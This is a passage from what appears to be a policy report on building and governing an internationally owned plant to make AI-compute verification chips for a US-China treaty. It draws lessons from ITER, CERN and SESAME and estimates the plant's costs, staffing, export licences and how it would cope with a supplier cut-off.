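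The ITER Organization members' *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities* has the same gap. It makes the site inviolable and protects the organization's property from seizure. It also exempts ITER's goods from import and export bans, except those that fit the treaty's clause on peaceful use. Austria's promise to the IAEA laboratories contains no such exception. ITER must also follow French law on nuclear safety, and the French regulator has already made it pause construction.

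The United States did not join this agreement, whose six parties are the other ITER members, according to the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities*. Instead, President Bush's *Executive Order 13451* (2007) gave ITER the protections of a 1945 US law on international organizations. The US Department of Energy's *President Bush Issues Executive Order Designating ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) calls these protections "limited". The law lets a president narrow or withdraw them. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that organizations covered by the law have no more immunity than foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities.

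A plant that sold chips to data centres might well count as commercial, so an American court could hear claims against it and perhaps freeze its money in American banks. China would give the plant full immunity by treaty, while the United States would give it less and could reduce that further. Both countries should have to sign the same immunities agreement before either pays for construction.

### Russia at ITER since 2022

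When Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe had no legal way to remove it from ITER. Expulsion would have required an amendment to the ITER agreement, which Russia could veto. Europe couldn't leave either, because it is the host, and the host is the only member that may not withdraw. The reactor also needed parts that only Russia was making.

The most important part was a ring-shaped magnet, about nine metres across, for the top of the reactor. It left St Petersburg by sea in November 2022 and reached the site the following February, although the EU had by then closed its ports to most Russian ships. Russian staff kept their posts in France. They work for the ITER Organization, and the treaty forbids them to take instructions from any government.

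Russia has since sent some of its gyrotrons, devices that heat the reactor's fuel with microwaves, and installation had begun by 2025. Russia's first divertor dome was due in 2026. The ITER Organization has also extended its dependence on Russia. The 2024 schedule requires much more heating power than the original design, and Barabaschi says the organization is obtaining at least 40 more gyrotrons through agreements with Japan and Russia. Russian representatives attended the June 2026 council meeting with American, Chinese and European ones, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council* (2026).

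A project can therefore survive a war in which one member, Russia, is fighting a country armed by two others, Europe and the United States. This is better evidence of endurance than exists for any candidate host country. Russia had good reasons to stay, since it covers about an eleventh of the construction cost and gets access to all the results and to the inventions other members make for the project. The other members had reasons to keep Russia, because replacing its unique magnet would have taken years.

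Nexperia's European and Chinese sites also needed each other, and each still interrupted the other's supplies. Nobody gains a military advantage from stopping ITER, but a government that wanted to escape monitoring might gain a great deal by stopping a verification plant. If it were the only source of a machine the plant needed, it could hold back the next delivery by claiming to have found a fault.

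ITER is partly protected against the loss of a supplier because some of its parts have more than one. Japan and Russia both make gyrotrons for its heating system, and Europe and India are due to supply some too, so losing one source would slow the system's completion but not stop it. A chip plant could likewise use two companies each for its gases, pumps and power equipment, but there may be no second supplier for the most specialised machines.

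### CERN's council

Each CERN member state sends two delegates to the Council but has only one vote. Germany, which pays about a fifth of the members' contributions, has the same vote as Estonia. A simple majority settles most questions, budgets need two-thirds, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. Two-thirds of all members (17 of 25) can also vote to remove a member that fails to meet its obligations.

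These rules make decisions easier than at ITER because no single state can block a budget. They work partly because CERN's members have little to fear from one another there. Its founding convention says it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. An outvoted government may lose money or an experiment it wanted, but not a means of checking on a rival. The United States and China would be unlikely to let 17 other states decide who could inspect their data centres.

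Countries that are not members of CERN can still contribute to it. In 1997 the United States agreed to provide $531 million in money and parts for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine, and its detectors. The United States has observer status, which lets it attend Council meetings without voting. China takes part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. A chip plant could offer similar terms to countries that supplied materials or sample-testing laboratories, without giving them control over production.

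### The break with Russia and Belarus

Russia was also an observer, and its institutes had helped to build the collider's detectors. On 8 March 2022 the Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations with Russia. That June it said it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

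The decision applied to institutes, not nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay. Almost 500 scientists with Russian affiliations stood to lose access to CERN unless they found posts elsewhere. CERN also gave up about 40 million Swiss francs that Russia was due to contribute to an upgrade of the collider, and other institutes had to take over work that Russian teams had done on the detectors.

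In June 2024, CERN's Council decided not to end its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, so several hundred scientists linked to the institute could continue working with CERN. The institute's members include Kazakhstan, Egypt and Vietnam, but Russia pays about four-fifths of its budget. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine left after Russia's 2022 invasion.

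Supporters of the break argued that Russian institutes belonged to a state waging an illegal war. Many Russian university rectors had publicly endorsed the invasion, and the Kurchatov Institute, a major partner of CERN, also works for the Russian military. Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, wanted the Council to cut ties with the institute at Dubna too, because it regarded that institute as Russian in practice, whatever its legal form.

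Opponents of the break said that CERN had kept contacts open during the Cold War, even when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. They thought the break punished scientists who had no say in the war, some of whom had signed letters against it at personal risk. Keeping ties with Dubna preserved one channel and avoided punishing Dubna's non-Russian members. But the policy was hard to explain, because whether a Russian scientist could stay depended on which Russian institute paid their salary.

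For a chip treaty, CERN's ability to exclude Russia matters more than the arguments for doing so. Russia had no vote, and its cooperation agreement came up for renewal every five years. China would notice that a mainly European organization had excluded a country for its conduct in a war outside Europe's alliances, and would expect the same if it attacked Taiwan. China would therefore need full membership, an agreement with no renewal date and a ban on expulsion.

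CERN could also keep running after losing Russia, which a fab could not do after losing a toolmaker. One of the collider's detectors measures particles with about 76,000 crystals, most of them grown in Russia and the rest in Shanghai, and these still work without their makers' help. An etching machine needs parts and adjustments every few weeks, so a government could do more harm by withdrawing from a chip plant after it opened than by never joining.

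### SESAME and the banks

SESAME is a research centre in Jordan modelled on CERN. It has a synchrotron, a machine that speeds electrons around a ring to produce intense light, which scientists use to study materials, medicines and ancient objects. Iran and Israel are both members, along with Jordan, Egypt, Turkey, Pakistan, Cyprus and the Palestinian Authority.

In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to give $5 million towards completing the SESAME synchrotron. Israel, Jordan and Turkey paid, but Iran had not done so when SESAME opened in 2017. The project's leaders said that Iran was willing to pay but that sanctions on its banks prevented the transfer. SESAME had to open with less equipment than planned, and Iran remained a member but still owed the money.

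American sanctions can have this effect without mentioning SESAME, and without the host or the other members taking part in the decision. Banks normally settle dollar payments through accounts in the United States, where the government can block them. A payment in euros avoids American accounts, but a European bank that handled it might lose access to the dollar system, so many banks refuse anything connected with Iran.

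A state in arrears can also lose its vote. Iran lost its vote in the UN General Assembly in January 2022 because it owed too much in dues, which American sanctions had stopped it from paying. It regained the vote that month after South Korea, with the required American approval, paid about $18 million from Iranian money frozen there.

The United States couldn't isolate China as easily as Iran, because China has far larger banks and its own payment system. But in a serious crisis it might sanction the bank that held China's contribution. A chip plant could protect itself by collecting several years' dues in advance and keeping them in more than one currency and country. The treaty should also say that a member keeps its vote if a bank or another member's sanctions block its payment. In-kind contributions are harder for banks to block, but export controls could stop them.

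### A plant whose members distrust each other

ITER and CERN have managed without much protection against sabotage because their members want the same result. A country that supplied ITER with a bad magnet would ruin an experiment it was paying for, and tests would probably reveal the fault. But a country could gain by supplying a chip plant with a corrupted machine, and it would design the fault to pass the tests. ITER's inspectors have had trouble finding even accidental defects, such as leaks in a thermal shield that they discovered only after it had arrived in France.

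Physicists can also check CERN's claims. In 2012, two teams using different detectors announced that they had found the Higgs boson, and each could have exposed an error by the other. The chip plant's nearest equivalent would be a network of laboratories like the IAEA's. But the owners couldn't publish everything as CERN does, since a record of which chips went to which data centre could help an attacker.

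| Test | ITER | CERN | Chip plant on ITER's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Passes | Passes, but neither rival is a member | Passes, with a risk of deadlock |
| Covert access | Exposed, with little to gain | Exposed, with little to gain | Exposed, especially through sealed machines |
| Cut-off | Exposed, though Russia has kept delivering | Passes in part, as others took over Russian work | Fails, because export controls override the treaty |
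| Inspection | Passes in part, as suppliers can keep trade secrets | Passes | Fails if either rival can't examine a machine |
| Endurance | Passes so far | Failed for Russia | Uncertain |

In-kind contributions would be safe for things that can't alter a chip, such as the building, the water plant and the power supply. The rivals could divide these between their own companies to win support at home, as ITER's members did. The plant should buy the machines that touch or measure wafers, using cash from all the members. It could then choose machines that work together, make disclosure a condition of each purchase and let engineers from both rivals watch every installation.

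ITER's staffing model is worth copying only in part. Members can lend it employees, and it allocates posts roughly in proportion to their contributions, which helps governments feel that the project is theirs. But an engineer on loan to a chip plant would still depend on a government for their next job, so the plant would do better to hire its process engineers directly and limit each rival's appointees to observing.

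## Building and staffing an internationally owned plant

Nobody has published a design or budget for a plant that makes verification chips, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. Recent commercial plants give good evidence of what buildings and machines cost. There is much less evidence on how two rivals could staff a chip plant together or guarantee its supplies for decades, so any terms for staffing and supply can only be a draft.

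### How many wafers the plant needs

Suppose a treaty requires ten million working verification chips a year, each chip measures 50 square millimetres, and 80 percent of the chips made work. The plant then has to make 12.5 million chips a year. Wafers are round and chips are rectangular, so some chips at the edge are incomplete. For wafers of diameter *d* and chips of area *S*, engineers often estimate the number of whole chips on each wafer as π*d*²/(4*S*) − π*d*/√(2*S*). The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the chips lost at the edge.

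| Step | 300 mm wafer | 200 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area divided by chip area | 1,414 | 628 |
| Chips lost at the edge | 94 | 63 |
| Whole chips per wafer | 1,320 | 565 |
| Wafers a year for 12.5 million chips | About 9,500 | About 22,100 |
| Wafers a month | About 790 | About 1,840 |

Commercial plants are far larger. ESMC plans 40,000 wafers a month in Dresden, according to Evertiq's *ESMC holds topping-out ceremony at Dresden fab site* (2026), and VSMC plans 44,000 in Singapore. An older plant in Austin, Texas, can start about 33,000 of the smaller wafers a month, according to its owner, the American foundry SkyWater (2025). The treaty's chips would use about 2 percent of either new plant's capacity, or 5 to 6 percent of the Austin plant's.

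Fifty square millimetres may be too small for a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne would like it to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, though they accept that a less capable processor could work. One unit's share of Blackwell's 208 billion transistors is about 1.1 billion. Nvidia's chips had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre at 28 nanometres and about 2.4 million at 65, so a processor with that many transistors would measure roughly 80 square millimetres at 28 nanometres and 450 at 65. The 28-nanometre version would need about 1,300 large wafers a month, still a small number. The 65-nanometre version would need about 21,000 small wafers a month, nearly two-thirds of the Austin plant's capacity, and more if yields fell, as they usually do for large chips.

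### Idle machines or outside customers

At 790 wafers a month, the plant would have to leave most of its capacity idle or sell it. Buyers would probably be easy to find now, since VSMC's order book is full. Outside customers might also give governments a reason to keep the plant running, as carmakers did at Nexperia.

But work for outside customers would make inspection much harder. With a hundred customers, the overseers in Aarne and Petrie's scheme would constantly be unlocking machines for new designs, and a spy could slip in an altered recipe among them. Many customers would also refuse to let American and Chinese inspectors study their designs. The plant could make verification chips in separate runs and check every machine beforehand, but altered software inside a machine might survive the check.

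### Four ways to get a plant

| Route | Example | Cost | Time | Finest node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a 200 mm plant | SkyWater, Austin | $93 million | 4 months from agreement to handover | 65 nm |
| Build a 300 mm line | VSMC, Singapore | $7.8 billion | About 26 months from groundbreaking to planned mass production | 40 nm |
| Build a 300 mm line | ESMC, Dresden | More than €10 billion | About 40 months from groundbreaking to planned production | 12 nm |
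| Extend a research line | IHP, Germany | A few hundred million dollars (rough estimate) | 2 to 4 years (rough estimate) | 130 nm |
| Small-batch equipment | Minimal Fab, Japan | From $5.8 million in 2020 | About a year (rough estimate) | Around 1,000 nm |

Buying a working plant is the quickest route. In June 2025 SkyWater paid Infineon $73 million for the Austin plant and about $20 million for working capital, and took on about 1,000 employees. Elmos's Dortmund plant and SilTerra sold for similar prices, with SilTerra going for RM273 million in cash (roughly $65 million). After adjusting for Austin's smaller wafers, SkyWater paid about a thirtieth of what VSMC's owners are spending per unit of capacity.

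The price was low because the machines were old and the plant came with existing commitments. Infineon sold it with a long-term agreement to keep buying its chips, and a treaty organization would probably take on customers in the same way. People whom neither rival had watched would also have had access to the plant for decades, so overseers would have to replace its computers and take its machines apart, which might cost several times the purchase price. The plant would then be well suited to making simple signing chips. At 65 nanometres, such a chip would measure about 27 square millimetres, and making ten million a year would require fewer than 1,000 wafers a month.

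A new line would let both rivals watch from the first day of construction. VSMC's plant took about 22 months to build and had about 200 machines in trial operation when it opened, according to UDN. More than 99 percent of its first 40-nanometre chips passed their tests. If verification chips passed at the same rate, an internationally owned plant would need about 640 large wafers a month instead of 790.

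VSMC's speed depended on TSMC's process and on Taiwanese contractors that had long built TSMC's fabs. The contractors installed the clean rooms, the gas and chemical systems and the machines, according to 聯合新聞網's *台系半導體設備鏈整廠輸出 VSMC晶圓廠產能被訂光*. A treaty plant might want the same contractors, because less experienced builders would need more time. But the Taiwanese contractors would know where every pipe and cable ran, and Taiwan's government could stop them from working on a partly Chinese project.

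A research line would suit the first few thousand chips. At 130 nanometres, a 200 mm wafer holds about 269 signing chips of 100 square millimetres each, and about 215 of them work at 80 percent yield. Supplying 5,000 good chips would therefore take 24 wafers, which fit in one standard 25-wafer carrier. A line that could spare 100 wafers a month would make about 260,000 good chips a year. Costs are hard to predict because research institutes share buildings and staff among many projects. As a reference point, Europe's pilot line for advanced packaging has about €730 million for four and a half years.

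An electron-beam writer draws the circuit directly on the wafer and needs no masks, but it is slow. The writing time is the dose of charge the coating needs, multiplied by the exposed area and divided by the beam current. With a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a beam current of 100 nanoamperes, each exposed square centimetre takes 1,000 seconds. If the beam exposes 30 percent of a 50-square-millimetre chip, one layer takes 150 seconds. A single-beam machine could write one layer of 6,250 chips, enough for 5,000 good ones, in about 11 days, but one layer of 12.5 million chips would take 59 years. Electron-beam writing would also make sampling less effective, because someone who controls the beam can alter one chip without changing its neighbours.

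Minimal Fab is a set of small, standardised machines that process wafers half an inch across and need no clean room. The Japanese research institute AIST puts the system's manufacturing costs at between a hundredth and a thousandth of a normal plant's. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million. AIST and Japan's space agency, JAXA, have used the system to make prototype circuits for spacecraft, according to JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019). But only one chip of 50 square millimetres fits on each wafer, and Minimal Fab circuits have generally had features of about a micrometre or more, which would make even the signing chip larger than the wafer.

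A small line could still finish chips that a foundry had started. Japanese engineers have cut half-inch pieces from an ordinary 200 mm wafer and used Minimal Fab equipment to pattern a fifth layer of metal wiring on them. If both rivals watched a small line add the last wiring to a verification chip, the foundry would never have the complete circuit, which would make it harder to insert a useful Trojan. Inspectors would still have to check the transistors underneath.

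### What a small 300 mm line would cost

A plant needs every kind of machine however few wafers it makes, so one making 790 wafers a month would cost more than the roughly $140 million obtained by scaling down VSMC's cost in proportion to output. If a 28-nanometre line needs 60 kinds of machine and has two of each, at an average of $12 million per machine, the machines would cost $1.44 billion. If the building, power, water, packaging and laboratories cost another $1.1 billion, the total would be about $2.5 billion. Such a line might be able to process 5,000 wafers a month, about six times the 790 needed for the treaty.

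The plant would make 100 million verification chips over ten years, so construction would add $25 to the cost of each. Running costs of $300 million a year would add another $30. The most powerful AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and the total of $55 is about 0.2 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could bear an extra 1 to 2 percent for the whole monitoring system in typical conditions, and 5 percent if regulations required it. The enclosure and installation would probably cost more than the verification chip. Even so, the members could afford to leave the machines idle and would not need outside customers.

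The chip's design need not delay the plant, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. But building the plant could delay the treaty, because it could take most of the two to five years that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for making new chips with stronger security and replacing most of the existing stock. The rivals should start with a research line while they decide what the chip must do. They could then buy a 200 mm plant if a signing chip is enough, but would have to build the 300 mm line if they need a guarantee processor.

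### Machines from both blocs

The plant needs so few wafers that one machine of each kind could usually keep up, with a second as a spare. The spare could come from the other bloc. If the United States cut off an American etching machine, the plant could carry on with the Chinese one, but without a spare. This would work best for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. For immersion lithography, the plant could buy one machine each from ASML and Nikon, but both companies are in countries allied with the United States.

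Mixing machines from different makers takes extra engineering work, because two etching machines leave slightly different edges and engineers have to adjust later steps to suit each. If ten steps each had a choice of two machines, a wafer could take 1,024 different paths through the plant. Engineers could not test them all, so they would approve two paths, one using mainly American and allied machines and the other using Chinese machines wherever possible.

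A process licensed from a foundry is designed for particular machines, so engineers would have to develop most of the Chinese path from scratch. If 150 engineers spent 18 months on it at $150,000 a year each, their pay would total about $34 million. Running 500 test wafers a month at $3,000 each would add $27 million. The combined $61 million is small compared with the cost of the plant, and production could begin on the first path while engineers developed the second. Having two paths would also help inspectors, because a corrupted machine on one path might make its chips visibly different from those made on the other.

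Stocks of parts and materials would give the plant time if a supplier withdrew. These are rough estimates of how long they would last.

| Supply | How long a stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Finished chips | Ten years or more in dry storage, if they still fit new AI chips |
| Blank wafers | A few years in sealed boxes |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Six to twelve months under refrigeration |
| Chamber linings, seals and pump parts | Several years, depending on use |
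| Laser parts for lithography | One to two years at full output, longer at low output |
| Software keys and updates | No stock is possible without a permanent licence |

Parts that wear with use would last about six times as long at 790 wafers a month as at 5,000. If a line at full output used up parts worth 5 percent of the machines' price each year, it would spend $72 million a year. This plant might spend $20 million, which is more than a sixth of that because some parts age even when a machine is idle. A five-year stock would cost about $100 million, and the plant should buy it before making its first treaty chip.

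### How many people, and who employs them

VSMC expects to create 1,600 jobs, about three-quarters of them for professionals, managers and technicians, according to The Business Times' *VSMC斥资78亿美元在新加坡设芯片厂，押注“实体人工智能”需求*. ESMC plans to employ 2,000 people, dpa-AFX reports. A treaty plant would make about 2 percent as many wafers but could not cut its staff in proportion, because someone has to watch the machines day and night.

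| Group | People (rough estimate) |
|---|---|
| Operators and technicians, in five crews of 40 | 200 |
| Process and equipment engineers | 200 |
| Packaging and testing | 100 |
| Power, water and gas | 60 |
| Chip design, private keys and computers | 60 |
| Guards and access control | 80 |
| Administration | 50 |
| Observers, 50 from each rival | 100 |
| Total | 850 |

A week has 168 hours and each employee covers about 35 of them after holidays and training, so it takes five people to staff one observer post around the clock. Each rival's 50 observers could therefore fill ten posts, enough to watch the main production areas, the laboratories and the room where the plant loads private keys.

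The plant should employ its engineers directly. A government can decide the career of anyone it lends, so an engineer on loan would know that reporting his own government's tampering could end his career. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the United Nations, applied for asylum in the United States. The UN did not renew his contract when it ran out that December, although his superiors thought well of his work. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error in the tribunal's judgment.

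A treaty plant would have to borrow some engineers at first, because no international body has a pool of chip engineers. It would have to learn from whoever licensed its process, as ESMC is learning from TSMC. It could pair each borrowed engineer with a permanent employee who would take over within two years. Until then, the members should use the chips only for trials.

Vetting will not keep out every spy. Suppose 5 of 1,000 applicants work for an intelligence service, and checks catch 80 percent of spies but wrongly flag 5 percent of honest people. The plant would reject four spies and about 50 honest applicants, and one spy would get through. Each rival would want to run its own checks, but it would then learn which engineers had debts or family troubles that it could exploit. A joint office with its own investigators would be safer, and each rival could be allowed to reject a limited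 number of applicants without giving a reason.

The plant would have to stay trustworthy even if a few of its staff were spies. It could require two engineers, drawn at random from the pool of 200, to be present whenever anyone opened a machine. If three of the engineers worked for the same intelligence service, a draw would pair two of them about once in 6,600 times. With 20 pairs in each of three daily shifts, that would happen about three times a year. With random teams of three, all three spies would work together less than once in 50 years.

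### What Chinese engineers could see

The American rules on deemed exports would also affect whom the plant could hire. The Bureau of Industry and Security goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a Chinese citizen who has become a permanent resident of Canada as Canadian. The plant could probably hire such an engineer without an extra licence, but the Chinese government might not trust that person to look after its interests.

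An engineer can often learn to operate an American machine without a licence, but complete instructions for installing, maintaining, repairing and refurbishing it are more likely to need one. A Chinese engineer might therefore be able to run an American etching machine but not study its control software, where a change would be hardest to notice. To let both countries inspect the machines equally well, the United States would have to license the software and repair manuals for named Chinese staff before the plant bought the machine. China would have to do the same for American staff working on Chinese machines.

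The United States would also worry about China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Immunity in the host country would not protect a Chinese engineer's relatives in China. American agencies can also pressure American employees. The treaty should forbid both governments from asking staff for information about the plant, and require staff to report any such request to both governments.

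### Draft rules for the organization

The organization would own the land, the machines and permanent rights to the manufacturing process. The United States and China could each pay 35 percent of the cost, with the host and the other members sharing the remaining 30 percent. Members would hold no shares, so none could sell a stake or lose one to a creditor. According to NXP, each of VSMC's two owners is assured capacity in proportion to its stake. The treaty could follow this model by reserving half the plant's chips for the United States and half for China.

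| Decision | Who must agree | If they don't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily production and repairs | The director | Not applicable |
| New chip design, masks or recipes | Both rivals and most other members | The plant keeps making the old design |
| Five-year budget | Both rivals and most other members | The last budget continues, with inflation |
| Stopping production | Both rivals | Production continues |
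| Stopping for safety | The director alone, for up to 14 days | The council reviews the reasons |
| Appointing the director | Both rivals and most other members | The deputy, whom the council approved in advance, takes over |

Under these rules either rival could block a change, but neither could stop the plant by refusing to vote. The exception is the repair of a security flaw, because a rival that was secretly exploiting the flaw would have good reason to veto the repair. The treaty could require a rival that vetoed such a repair to give a technical reason within 30 days to a panel of experts from other countries. If the panel rejected the reason, the repair would go ahead.

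Petrie and Aarne describe a way to reduce the number of such votes. The plant could make an FPGA, a programmable chip whose logic engineers set after manufacture, so they could correct many faults without changing a mask. The chip's regular structure might also make it easier to inspect, and rivals could publicly audit the settings. An FPGA needs much more silicon than a fixed circuit for the same work and runs more slowly, so it would suit a signing chip better than a processor that handles all of an AI chip's traffic.

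The host agreement could start from Austria's promises to the IAEA and add exemptions from emergency orders, wartime export bans and laws that permit spying. The host should also let the plant's owners remove the machines if it breaks the agreement. Before construction begins, the host could deposit money with an international bank to pay for moving them. The deposit would mainly give the host a reason to keep the agreement.

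### Export licences written into the treaty

Because ordinary export licences expire and governments can withdraw them, the treaty could grant the plant a standing licence from every state that supplies it. An annex would list each machine and its spare parts, software updates, repairs and manuals, and a replacement of the same type would qualify automatically. The licence would cover deliveries to both rivals' data centres, including those that use Huawei's processors. It would last until five years after the treaty ends. Only the treaty's tribunal could suspend it, and no state could use its export law to refuse a delivery.

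The promise would be easier to enforce in some countries than in others. The Dutch constitution puts some treaty provisions above Dutch statutes, so a court in The Hague might order the government to let ASML's engineers travel. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. Congress could pass a law to protect the licence from the Commerce Department, but it could also repeal that law. China's courts would be unlikely to overrule their government in a dispute with Washington.

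The licence would therefore be most useful before a crisis, because it would let the plant lawfully collect what it needed. Toolmakers could leave repair manuals, drawings and source code with a custodian in the host country. If a toolmaker stopped servicing its machines for 60 days, the custodian would give the material to the plant. The copies would have to be there in advance, since a government could easily stop a company from sending them later.

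### When a member leaves

Arms control treaties often let members leave at short notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after giving six months' notice. A chip treaty would need a longer notice period, because the rival still in the treaty would have to find another source of chips. VSMC needs about 26 months to go from groundbreaking to mass production, so 30 months' notice would be reasonable if the rival had to build a replacement plant.

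During that time the departing state would keep paying, supplying parts and accepting chips, and its inspectors would stay. For five years afterwards, it could not reclaim its machines or cancel its licences. To help enforce these rules, each rival could deposit $1 billion that it would lose by leaving early. That is small compared with what the largest AI companies spend on data centres each year, so it would deter a government only if the government also feared other consequences, such as retaliation by a rival.

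### When a supplier stops servicing

Suppose in the plant's fifth year the United States accuses China of hiding a data centre and orders American toolmakers to stop servicing the plant. It calls the order a security measure and stays in the treaty. The tribunal would probably rule against the United States, but might take months to do so.

In the first month, American service engineers leave and the machines' makers switch off remote support. Production continues because the machines still work and parts are in stock. But the departing engineers were the last people to work on several machines, so Chinese inspectors lose confidence in the recent chips and demand that the plant hold them back until it has checked the control software. If the plant has a year's supply of older chips in storage, the delay does not affect data centres. Building that stock would have taken about two months of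 full production.

During the first year, machines begin to fail. Suppose the plant has two each of 25 kinds of machine that come mainly from American makers, and the line stops if both machines of any one kind break down beyond repair. Each American machine might have a 30 percent chance of failing this way within the year if the plant has no spare parts or manuals, 10 percent if it has both, and 2 percent if the maker still services the machine. The chance that both machines of one kind fail is the product of their separate chances.

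| Two machines of each kind | Chance that the line still runs after a year |
|---|---|
| Both American, without stocks or manuals | 9% |
| Both American, with stocks and manuals | 78% |
| One American with stocks and manuals, one from elsewhere | 95% |

These chances hold only if machines fail independently. If an American maker's software keys all expired on the same day, a second machine from that maker would stop along with the first. The 95 percent figure also depends on finding a second maker for all 25 kinds of machine. The plant might not find one for its best inspection machines. As those drifted out of adjustment, overseers would have less evidence that the chips were sound, and the plant could end up making chips that neither rival fully trusted.

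After the first year, the design becomes the main problem. American design software may have stopped working, and new AI chips may need a verification chip with different connections. Verification chips of the old design could still go into data centres that use older AI hardware. A three-processor version of the paired-chip design, which Petrie and Aarne also describe, would help. Every device would carry one American, one Chinese and one treaty processor from the start, and any two that agreed could outvote the third. Later devices could omit the treaty processor, though a disagreement between the remaining two would lock the device.

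China could do similar damage more slowly, by blocking rare-earth parts and servicing for Chinese-made machines. The plant would then switch to the American and allied path and draw on its stocks. It would be in the most danger if both governments stopped servicing at once, because neither path would have a working supplier.

The treaty could discourage such a stoppage by barring both rivals from installing AI chips for which they did not already have verification chips whenever the plant failed to deliver. A government that stopped the plant to escape monitoring would also halt its own new data centres. But the country with more computing power would keep its lead during the freeze, and might cause one for that reason. The treaty could set a time limit, such as six months, after which the other rival could install AI chips under emergency inspection but the government that stopped the plant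 could not.
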